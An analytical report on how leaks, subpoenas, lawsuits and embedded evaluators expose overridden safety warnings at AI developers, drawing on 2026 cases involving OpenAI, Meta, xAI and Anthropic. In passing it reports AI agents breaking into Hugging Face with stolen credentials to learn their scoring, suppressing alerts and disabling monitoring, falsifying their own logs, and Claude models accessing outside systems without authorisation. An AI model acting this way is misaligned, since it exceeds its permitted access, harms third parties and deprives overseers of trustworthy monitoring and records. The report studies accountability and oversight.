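It is hard to measure how often companies punish whistleblowers, partly because many cases never become public. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses 30 cases randomly sampled from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

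| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Met retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Saw their career benefit | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report inside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their final report outside it | At least 83% |

Some figures are given as ranges because information is missing. At least 17 people faced retaliation, and three more may have. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

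Beri and Baker acknowledge the sample's main weakness, which is that it contains famous people whose disclosures succeeded. It therefore cannot show how often whistleblowing works. This bias could also raise or lower the retaliation figure. A dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, but people whom a company frightens into silence never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Anonymous sources are probably rare in the sample because they seldom become famous.

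The most useful result for reconstructing decisions may be that half of these people first complained internally. Such a complaint can leave a dated record of the warning and who received it. An employee who goes straight to a journalist may expose the same danger without creating evidence that executives knew about it.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a response to the report by the campaign group Demand Progress, she objected that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

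OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders also cannot prove that it wasn't, because the evidence is in confidential personnel files.

Knowing why OpenAI dismissed her would not show whether it overrode her warning about adult mode. The company could have dismissed her for a legitimate reason and still ignored the warning, or punished her unfairly and then fixed the safeguards. OpenAI had not yet released the feature when the Journal published its report, so no launch had gone ahead against her advice.

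### Anonymous reports

Staff at AI developers now seem to speak to journalists anonymously far more often than the 30-case sample suggests. *Anonymous Sources*, a page by the advocacy group AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), lists 16 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026 that the group connects with AI safety. The list is broad enough to include a report about delayed data centres and one about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, neither of which involved an employee warning about a product.

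More than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI gave The Washington Post internal documents and an account of how xAI had made its Grok chatbot a source of sexual images. They said safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could be used to create child sexual abuse material. For most of 2025, the safety organisation had only two or three people. Days after the story appeared, French police raided xAI's offices.

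In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They also said some tests used earlier versions of a model rather than the one released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supported part of this account, according to AIWI. The eight people described a weaker process but did not identify a particular fault that OpenAI knew about when it launched a model.

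| Test | Adult mode | Grok's sexual images | OpenAI's shorter testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a particular harm | Passes: harm to users and child exploitation | Passes: child sexual abuse material | In part: testers might miss dangerous abilities |
| Came before the decision | Passes: before any release | In part: repeated warnings, but no exact dates | Not shown |
| Reached someone able to stop or change the product | Not shown: no named recipient | In part: "management" | Not shown |
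| Went ahead unresolved | Not shown: unreleased at the time | In part: risky features continued, with few safety staff | Not shown: no specific objection |
| Record of what the decider knew | Not shown | In part: internal documents, but no named decider | Not shown |
| Company's answer | Dismissal unrelated to her concerns | Omitted from AIWI's summary | Omitted from AIWI's summary |

The Grok case is the strongest of the three, but a reader would need the dated warnings and the managers' replies to call it an override. AIWI omits the companies' replies, which is a weakness because a reply might show that a manager had answered the objection.

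A leaked 200-page Meta document contained rules permitting the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist, apparently the people responsible for raising objections, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it after Reuters published the story in August 2025. The document proves what the company had decided to allow, but the published account does not identify anyone who objected beforehand.

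Anonymity may also be getting harder to keep. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one source, that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, email and Slack messages. Staff gave it news articles based on leaks, and it searched for employees who had access to the leaked information. Haugen's precaution of photographing her screen would not defeat such a search, because it starts from the published text rather than a record of downloads.

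### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to carry out an independent inquiry.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but gave no details. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and did not connect them with METR or Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers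 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, and each gave a separate account.

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
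- Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor advanced models. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September.

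The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about confidential information while doing sincere safety work, and a company could enforce that rule more harshly against people who had become inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the rules, the messages the three sent, and examples of how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes, but OpenAI has published none of these.

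SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if his account is accurate. Sending information to METR is not in itself a protected report, because METR is a private organisation rather than a government authority or a manager. He would have a better case if he had also raised a qualifying danger with his managers and could show that doing so contributed to his dismissal. The law therefore does not fully protect employees who supply information to outside evaluators.

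Neither account identifies a product that OpenAI released over the researchers' objections. The firings may still affect what outsiders learn about later releases. The three wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up, and they worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify restricting METR's access.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer under contract. The assessor can examine internal material with the company's permission, so no employee has to leak it.

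METR used such access to investigate the break-in, in which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in late August, METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently more to learn how the evaluation would score them than to steal the answers.

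The public learned much from this that OpenAI's announcement alone could not have credibly shown. But METR was investigating the agents, and an account of their reasoning does not establish which managers knew about the earlier warning signs or what those managers decided to do. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to longer-lasting arrangements. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

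| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI kept working with METR, although the three researchers had feared it would stop. Whether OpenAI narrowed METR's access depends on the agreed scope. An assessor whose contract covers only a model's abilities could report well on a dangerous fault without ever seeing the email in which an executive decided to launch anyway.

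A company has good grounds to redact a password or instructions for an attack, but redacting the name of the person who received a warning would make it impossible for readers to tell whether anyone overrode it. Delaying publication can also be reasonable while engineers repair a fault, but a warning published after the launch comes too late for the first users.

Anthropic compares its METR assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there by agreement. SB 53 gives evaluation companies no protection from retaliation, and an assessor who publishes something embarrassing may worry that the developer won't renew the contract.

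Assessors could still supply evidence that leaks and lawsuits rarely do. An assessor who stayed for several years could record the safety objections raised before every planned launch, including those that turned out to be harmless and those that executives postponed. These records would show how often employees' warnings were right and how often the company acted on them.

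## Subpoenas and lawsuits against AI developers

A state attorney general can order a company to hand over documents it would rather withhold, whereas an embedded assessor sees what the developer has agreed to show. Several states began investigating after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By late November, those investigations had made few, if any, of OpenAI's internal messages public. Lawsuits over charity law, copyright and child safety had revealed more, though often about subjects other than the dangers of a model.

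### What Alabama asked for

Fifteen states led by Iowa demanded transparency from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They also told the company to keep everything "relating in any way" to the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The letter could not force OpenAI to produce anything, but if relevant messages later disappeared, the company could hardly say it had not expected an investigation.

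Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum* contains 16 requests, dated 20 August and due on 14 September. Most concern the break-in itself: which staff took part in the testing, how OpenAI found out, what safety measures it had in place, who suffered losses, and whether its models had entered other systems without permission. Three requests deal directly with internal warnings. Alabama told OpenAI to:

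- name every employee, officer and agent who had raised any concern or complaint about the safety or security of model testing
- produce all documents relating to those concerns
- produce its policies for keeping evaluations safe, along with any concerns that such policies were lacking.

A full answer to Alabama's demands would make it much easier to reconstruct how a warning was handled. Alabama defined "relating to" broadly enough to cover a manager's reply as well as the original warning. It demanded every draft of each document, which would show whether someone had softened a presentation before executives saw it. For emails, it demanded the names of anyone blind-copied, the times each was sent and received, and the code linking each reply to the message it answers. OpenAI also had to list whatever it withheld as privileged, and the person in charge of the search had to swear that nobody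 had concealed or altered anything.

The two requests about employees' concerns, however, cover the testing of models, not their release. They would not cover the concerns of a researcher who thought a chatbot was too dangerous to launch but had no complaint about how the company tested it. They also have no start date or limit on subject, so OpenAI could reasonably object that "any concern" about any test, raised by anyone who has ever worked there, is too much to search for in 25 days.

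Employees might not welcome the first of these requests either. To comply, OpenAI would have to compile a list of everyone who had complained about the safety of its testing, and its lawyers would keep a copy.

### California's complaint

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some security incidents in general terms.

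If that description is accurate, California had received no internal messages. OpenAI had already shared everything on the list with someone outside the company, so none of it could show which employee had warned which manager. But OpenAI had only had about seven weeks to answer the September subpoena, while Minnesota needed 16 months just to get the cigarette companies' indexes. OpenAI might still have produced more after a thin first response.

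According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public has this number only in the state's paraphrase, and the complaint's introduction does not explain what counted as a loss of control or when the incidents happened. If engineers had recorded dozens of these incidents before July, the managers who continued testing had been warned repeatedly. If OpenAI found most of them later by searching old logs, the number is evidence of poor monitoring, not of overridden warnings. California says OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents, which an investigator would need to tell these possibilities apart.

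The state is also less definite about what OpenAI knew than some of the coverage suggests. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the state as alleging that OpenAI had ignored obvious signs. The difference matters because only a manager who noticed a sign and ignored it could have overridden a warning.

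California may be able to win without naming an executive who knew of a particular warning and went ahead, because neither of its claims requires this. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. Smalley reports that it wants a judge to order changes and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

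OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. This fairly answers the charge of general secrecy, but it does not address the specific complaint that OpenAI gave investigators little beyond what it had already published.

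Some of the state's evidence came from those publications. Boone notes that California cited OpenAI's own early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This creates an unfortunate incentive to publish less, because a developer that had published nothing would have given the state less to quote.

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress sent OpenAI several requests that autumn, none of them subpoenas. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for records about the agents' conduct and about reports that OpenAI had limited the independent inquiry into the break-in (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.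 In October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's models paused until there was independent oversight (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

Senator Josh Hawley's demand came closest to addressing overridden warnings. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that the company had continued testing after detecting the behaviour. Whether it was reckless depends on who had detected what, and whether they understood it.

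OpenAI publicly replied to Hawley and Van Hollen that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). If it gave them nothing more, the senators would have little immediate recourse. Blumenthal and Van Hollen belonged to the Senate's minority party and could not issue a subpoena without Republican votes. Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee, had a better chance of getting one.

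### Enforcing a subpoena, and suing instead

An attorney general usually cannot punish a company directly for disobeying a subpoena. The two sides normally first negotiate whose files the company will search, for which dates and with which search terms. If they cannot agree, the state asks a judge to enforce the subpoena. The judge decides whether the state has authority to investigate, whether the documents are reasonably relevant, and whether the demand is too vague or burdensome, but does not decide at this stage whether the company broke the law. Once the judge orders the company to comply, refusing can be contempt of court, which carries fines and other penalties.

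Alabama sent its subpoena by post to OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI could also dispute whether Alabama's courts have power over it, and the state might need a California court's help.

A state that sues can use the ordinary powers of discovery. California can now question OpenAI's executives under oath, require the company to admit or deny specific facts in writing, and seek records from others, such as Hugging Face. If OpenAI defies the judge's orders, the judge can fine it, stop it from using certain evidence, treat disputed facts as proved or, in an extreme case, rule against it without a trial.

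The lawsuit also restricts the state. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case and can demand documents from California. The state's own demands must be relevant to its claims, and a judge might stop it from using investigative subpoenas to gather evidence for a case already in court. These limits should not exclude employees' warnings. If staff reported that monitoring was inadequate while OpenAI publicly described it as robust, their messages would be among the best evidence that the public statements were misleading.

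Other states had already sued over ChatGPT, and their cases may cover the launch decisions that Alabama's requests do not. Florida sued first, in June, and accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. This comes close to alleging that OpenAI overrode the warnings, but a press release cannot prove it. In October, Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Boone counted at least eight states with such lawsuits by mid-November.

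### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission reached trial long before any of the states' cases. Fortune (2024) reported that when he sued in 2024, OpenAI suspected he wanted to use discovery to study a competitor's technology and asked the court to supervise his demands especially closely. Many of the private texts and emails shown at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026 concerned money and control. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers used some of them to portray Musk as power-hungry.

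Safety came up because Musk's lawyers argued that neglecting it was part of abandoning the mission. In May a witness told the jury that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had deployed GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had reviewed the model. The witness thought the risk had been small and was more concerned about the missed review. The testimony is good evidence of a skipped procedure, and it shows that a partner could release OpenAI's model before OpenAI had finished reviewing it. But nobody described a warning about what the model might do in India, and Microsoft, not OpenAI, made the release.

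Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, contending that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, who said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

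The same day, the jury watched parts of a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, who said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If her account is accurate, it matters for reconstructing any decision from her time on the board, because directors who received incomplete information may, like Boeing's, never have heard a warning. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI had closed her team in 2024 and shifted its focus towards commercial products. She spoke about the company's priorities and did not identify a dangerous product that somebody had refused to stop.

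On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury, which deliberated for two hours, was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to DW. She said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The ruling left Musk's main arguments "largely unaddressed", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*. The testimony about India and GPT-4 Turbo is therefore public, but no court has decided what it proves.

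### Warnings in the publishers' case

The news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement obtained much blunter messages. A memorandum unsealed on 17 September 2026 quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, writing internally that publishers faced an "existential threat". He considered the AI products already "largely substitutive" and expected them to become more so as they improved. Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, called the alleged copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" and suggested it might be the largest theft of labour in history (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*).

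Both men identified a particular harm, but it was to publishers' livelihoods and did not involve a model behaving dangerously. Hecht was plainly objecting. Turley ran the product, and his remark reads more like a forecast that it would beat its competitors, which is not necessarily a request to stop it. The publishers cite the messages to show that the companies knew their products would compete with journalism. That can help in a copyright case, where judges consider whether copying damages the market for the original. To establish an override, an investigator would also need to know when the two men wrote, who read their messages and what the recipients decided.

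### Parental controls for Meta's chatbots

New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta produced evidence much closer to an overridden safety warning at an AI developer. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that the state had filed in court, in which Meta's child safety staff objected to chatbots that could engage in romantic role play involving minors. In early 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI work had refused and said the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's.

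Meta responded that New Mexico had chosen documents selectively, and that even these recorded Zuckerberg's instruction that sexually explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. He may therefore have thought that limiting content dealt with the danger and made a parental switch unnecessary. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 and suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026.

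The evidence resembles Anna Stepanov's note about Facebook's ranking system, except that this employee had apparently heard of Zuckerberg's decision only from other managers. It is still the best-documented possible case of an overridden safety warning that any lawsuit has produced about an AI product.

| Test | GPT-4 in India | Turley on publishers | Meta's parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a particular harm | Not shown: a missed review | Passes, but not a safety harm | Passes: sexualised chats involving minors |
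| Came before the decision | Not shown | Not shown: no particular decision | Passes: staff asked before leaders refused |
| Reached someone able to stop or change the product | Not shown | In part: he ran the product himself | Passes: leaders of generative AI |
| Went ahead unresolved | Not shown: no warning to resolve | Not shown: no refused request | In part: Meta says it limited explicit content |
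| Record of what the decider knew | Not shown | In part: his own message | In part: a colleague's second-hand account |

### The claim that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Anonymous sources alleged that the company had squeezed the model's safety testing into a single week, and plaintiffs have since made a more serious version of the allegation in lawsuits.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that, according to three anonymous people, OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers so that the company could meet a launch date set by its leaders. One of the three said that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that the testing had taken a week and conceded that the timing had been squeezed, but said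 that a week had been enough. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

The basic fact is therefore fairly secure, since someone speaking for the company's side agreed with it. But it falls well short of overriding a safety warning, because the staff complained about the schedule, and the Post did not describe any fault that anyone had found in GPT-4o or expected to find with more time.

By August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, had made the allegation in a lawsuit. A later case concerns Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on his behalf, Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and "compressed months of safety testing into a single week".

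This version names Altman as the person who overruled the safety team, whereas the Post's sources said that leaders had set a date. It also alleges months of lost testing, whereas the Post described one hurried set of tests. Lines's lawyers may have evidence for both changes, but the employee they quote about the after-party is the Post's anonymous source, so repeating the quotation in several complaints does not add independent witnesses.

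The complaint also presents some of its supporting material out of chronological order. It quotes a warning by OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then alleges that OpenAI "instead" rushed GPT-4o to market. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as joint head of a safety team, published those words on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch. Likewise, OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" concerned an update from April 2025. It proves that the model later had a serious fault, but doesn't show whether anyone had predicted it before the launch.

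The complaint does include sworn testimony. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony for the Musk trial that Altman was "creating chaos" and telling different people opposite things, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Her testimony bears on whether to believe Altman's account of a disputed conversation, but it does not describe the week of testing. No sworn account of that week appears to have become public.

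| Test | Washington Post, July 2024 | Lines's complaint | Murati's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a particular harm | In part: fear of missing catastrophic dangers, but no specific fault | In part: general alarm about safety | Not shown |
| Came before the decision | In part: staff complained about the schedule, undated | In part: alleged, but the quoted warning came after the launch | Not shown |
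| Reached someone able to stop or change the product | In part: unnamed leaders set the date | Alleged: Altman | Not shown for GPT-4o |
| Went ahead unresolved | Disputed: OpenAI said a week was enough | Alleged | Not shown |
| Record of what the decider knew | Not shown | Not shown: no message from Altman quoted | Not shown |

Even if Lines proved that Altman had cut the tests short, that would not show that OpenAI had overridden a warning about the harm Lines suffered. The hurried tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons. A model could pass a thorough version of them and still encourage a suicidal person's delusions. The most useful evidence would be a spring 2024 message in which an employee asked for time to study how GPT-4o affected vulnerable users, and the reply.

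### What reaches the public

If such a message exists and Altman answered it, whether anyone outside OpenAI ever reads it depends first on the subject of the lawsuit. The publishers' lawyers could not easily demand it, because it isn't about copying. Musk's lawyers might have argued that it showed neglect of the mission. In Lines's case it would be central, and OpenAI would probably have to produce it unless it was privileged.

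Producing it to Lines's lawyers would not make it public, because judges routinely approve protective orders in cases like this. There are good reasons for these orders, since an AI developer's files contain other people's private conversations, trade secrets, and security details that could help an attacker. But companies usually decide initially which documents to mark as confidential, and they can easily include an embarrassing email.

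The message would be most likely to become public if one side attached it to a court filing or showed it to a jury. US courts presume that the public may see evidence a judge is asked to rely on, so a company that wants it sealed has to justify the secrecy. Turley's and Hecht's remarks became public through such a filing. But because lawyers choose what to attach, the public could see only the employee's request or only Altman's reply.

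A settlement can stop the process at any point, as Meta's did before Zuckerberg could testify in the states' trial. If OpenAI settled with Lines before trial, his lawyers would probably have to return or destroy the confidential documents, and the message would stay in the company's files. An injured person with medical bills has little reason to turn down a good offer for a public archive. A state can afford to hold out for an archive, as Minnesota did with the cigarette companies, and California could make releasing OpenAI's internal safety records a condition of settling.

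## Whether the precedents carry over to AI developers

Whether Facebook, Boeing and the cigarette makers are useful precedents for AI depends on when the public can see a company's records, as well as whether it can see them at all. California could insist that OpenAI open its safety records to the public, but an archive that opens years after a disaster does little for the people who were hurt. The argument that these companies are useful precedents has five premises.

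1. Employees in those industries put important safety warnings in writing.
2. Leaks, official demands and lawsuits brought the warnings to outsiders.
3. Employees of AI developers also write their warnings down.
4. The same routes can reach AI developers' records.
5. Exposure comes soon enough to prevent much of the harm.

If all five premises hold, the public can rely on leaks and court-ordered disclosure to reveal when an AI developer overrides its staff's safety warnings. The premise about timing is the weakest.

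### What the older cases establish

The Facebook, Boeing and cigarette company cases can't show that most warnings are in writing, because nobody can count the warnings that employees never wrote down. These cases became precedents because the companies' documents came out, and a company whose engineers warned each other only by telephone would not be among them.

The argument can rest on a weaker claim. In a large company, the people who find a fault, repair it and set the schedule are usually different people, so they can hardly deal with a technical problem without writing about it. Boeing repeated the slow test pilot's result in six internal documents, even though it was embarrassing. Even R.J. Reynolds, which didn't want Jim Fredrickson to write a final report on cancer-causing chemicals, had him keep laboratory notebooks.

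Outsiders often obtained the warnings without the company's response to them. This was true of most of Haugen's documents, although the states' lawsuit against Meta later revealed Zuckerberg's own message about cosmetic surgery filters. Leaks, demands and lawsuits can therefore expose an overridden warning, but nobody knows how many companies overrode one and kept the records private.

### Warnings from people and logs from agents

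Some employees of AI developers do write warnings down, including the Meta staff who asked for parental controls on chatbots. But Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could count as relatively small businesses by number of employees, and in a small company a researcher can raise a problem with an executive in person rather than in writing. AI agents also do much of the work now, so the first sign of danger may appear in a log that nobody reads.

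Those logs could make AI developers easier to investigate than Boeing was, because no investigator could have searched every conversation in the 737 MAX programme. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

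However, an agent's log does not by itself show that anyone overrode a warning. If one agent reports a fault to another and no person reads the message, somebody may still be responsible for the fault, but nobody has knowingly ignored a warning. Investigators would need to know which employees opened the log, and when. The logs may also be unreliable. A UN scientific panel reported that agents in OpenAI's tests had falsified their own activity logs, and Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the system monitoring an agent should write the record instead of the agent.

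Small staffs can both encourage and discourage leaks. Researchers who can easily find work at a rival have less to lose by speaking out. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The accusation got attention, but it doesn't identify a particular fault, and someone who has left can no longer look up the messages that would. Sources are also harder to hide in a small team. For most of 2025 xAI's safety organisation had two or three people, so blacking out a name on one of its documents would have protected almost nobody.

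### Trade secrets and the missing certification file

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) argues that many algorithms are hard to obtain in discovery because they are proprietary. Lawsuits can still reveal safety warnings inside an AI developer, because an email asking to postpone a launch is an ordinary business record, and a judge can let the opposing lawyers read it without making the company's code public.

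Officials are applying the same routes to AI developers. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over subjects including its data practices and its handling of minors. Lawsuits have also produced internal messages, though mostly about copyright, money or children.

Security justifies secrecy better than trade secrets do, because an objection to a model's release may describe an attack that still works. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that secrecy should cover a record's contents but never its existence. Outsiders would then at least know that someone had objected and that a document existed to request later.

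AI developers also have no equivalent of the certification file that an aircraft manufacturer builds up with the FAA. The House committee could compare Boeing engineers' messages to each other with what Boeing had told the regulator. No US agency has to approve an AI model before release, so there is often no official account to compare with the internal one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they describe. But Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company with a weak plan could override a warning and still comply.

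Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must normally give the EU's AI Office a safety report on a model by the time they put it on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission would not have to wait for an injured person to sue before using these powers.

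### How long exposure took

The table takes one important warning from each industry. The dates for Boeing and tobacco are the latest likely ones, since parts of the story may have come out earlier.

| | Facebook | Boeing | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key warning | April 2020: proposal to extend the ranking fix | November 2012: slow pilot's "catastrophic" result | 1953: Teague's survey linking smoking and cancer |
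| Exposure | September 2021 | By September 2020 | By 1998 |
| Years between | 1.4 | Up to 7.9 | Up to 45 |
| What triggered exposure | An employee's leak | Two crashes, then requests from Congress | Minnesota's lawsuit |
| Harm already done | Disputed: false posts spread further, with no measured change in political attitudes | 346 deaths | Decades of disease and death |

The delay between warning and exposure depends on which warning is counted. In December 2015, an engineer asked about Boeing's reliance on one sensor, less than five years before the House committee's final report. Margaret Gould Stewart's objection to the cosmetic surgery filters became public through the states' lawsuit about three and a half years after she raised it. Three cases are far too few to establish a typical delay, but the only exposure within two years came from an insider who acted without waiting for an accident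 or a court order.

The figure for tobacco overstates how long the public went without any warning. Bommasani and colleagues write that a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and that the US surgeon general formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Scientists could study cigarettes without the manufacturers' permission because anyone could buy them.

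Outsiders cannot examine an AI model that exists only inside a company without the company's consent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. During such periods, an employee's warning may be the only evidence of a danger. METR has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only because the companies agreed to it. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment of its kind across companies.

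The clearest comparable case at an AI developer took about two years to become public. By early 2024, Meta's child safety staff had asked for parental controls on its chatbots. The public learned in January 2026 that Meta had refused, three months after the company had announced such controls anyway. Two years is a short time in litigation but a long time in AI development. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so documents about GPT-4o would reveal little about the faults of GPT-6 Astra, though they might reveal a lot about how the company treats objections.

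### When the first disaster is the worst

Whether exposure comes soon enough to prevent harm depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If a fault would injure 1,000 people a year for ten years, exposing it after two years could spare up to 8,000 of them. Exposing it a day later would spare no one if the fault injured all 10,000 people in a single day.

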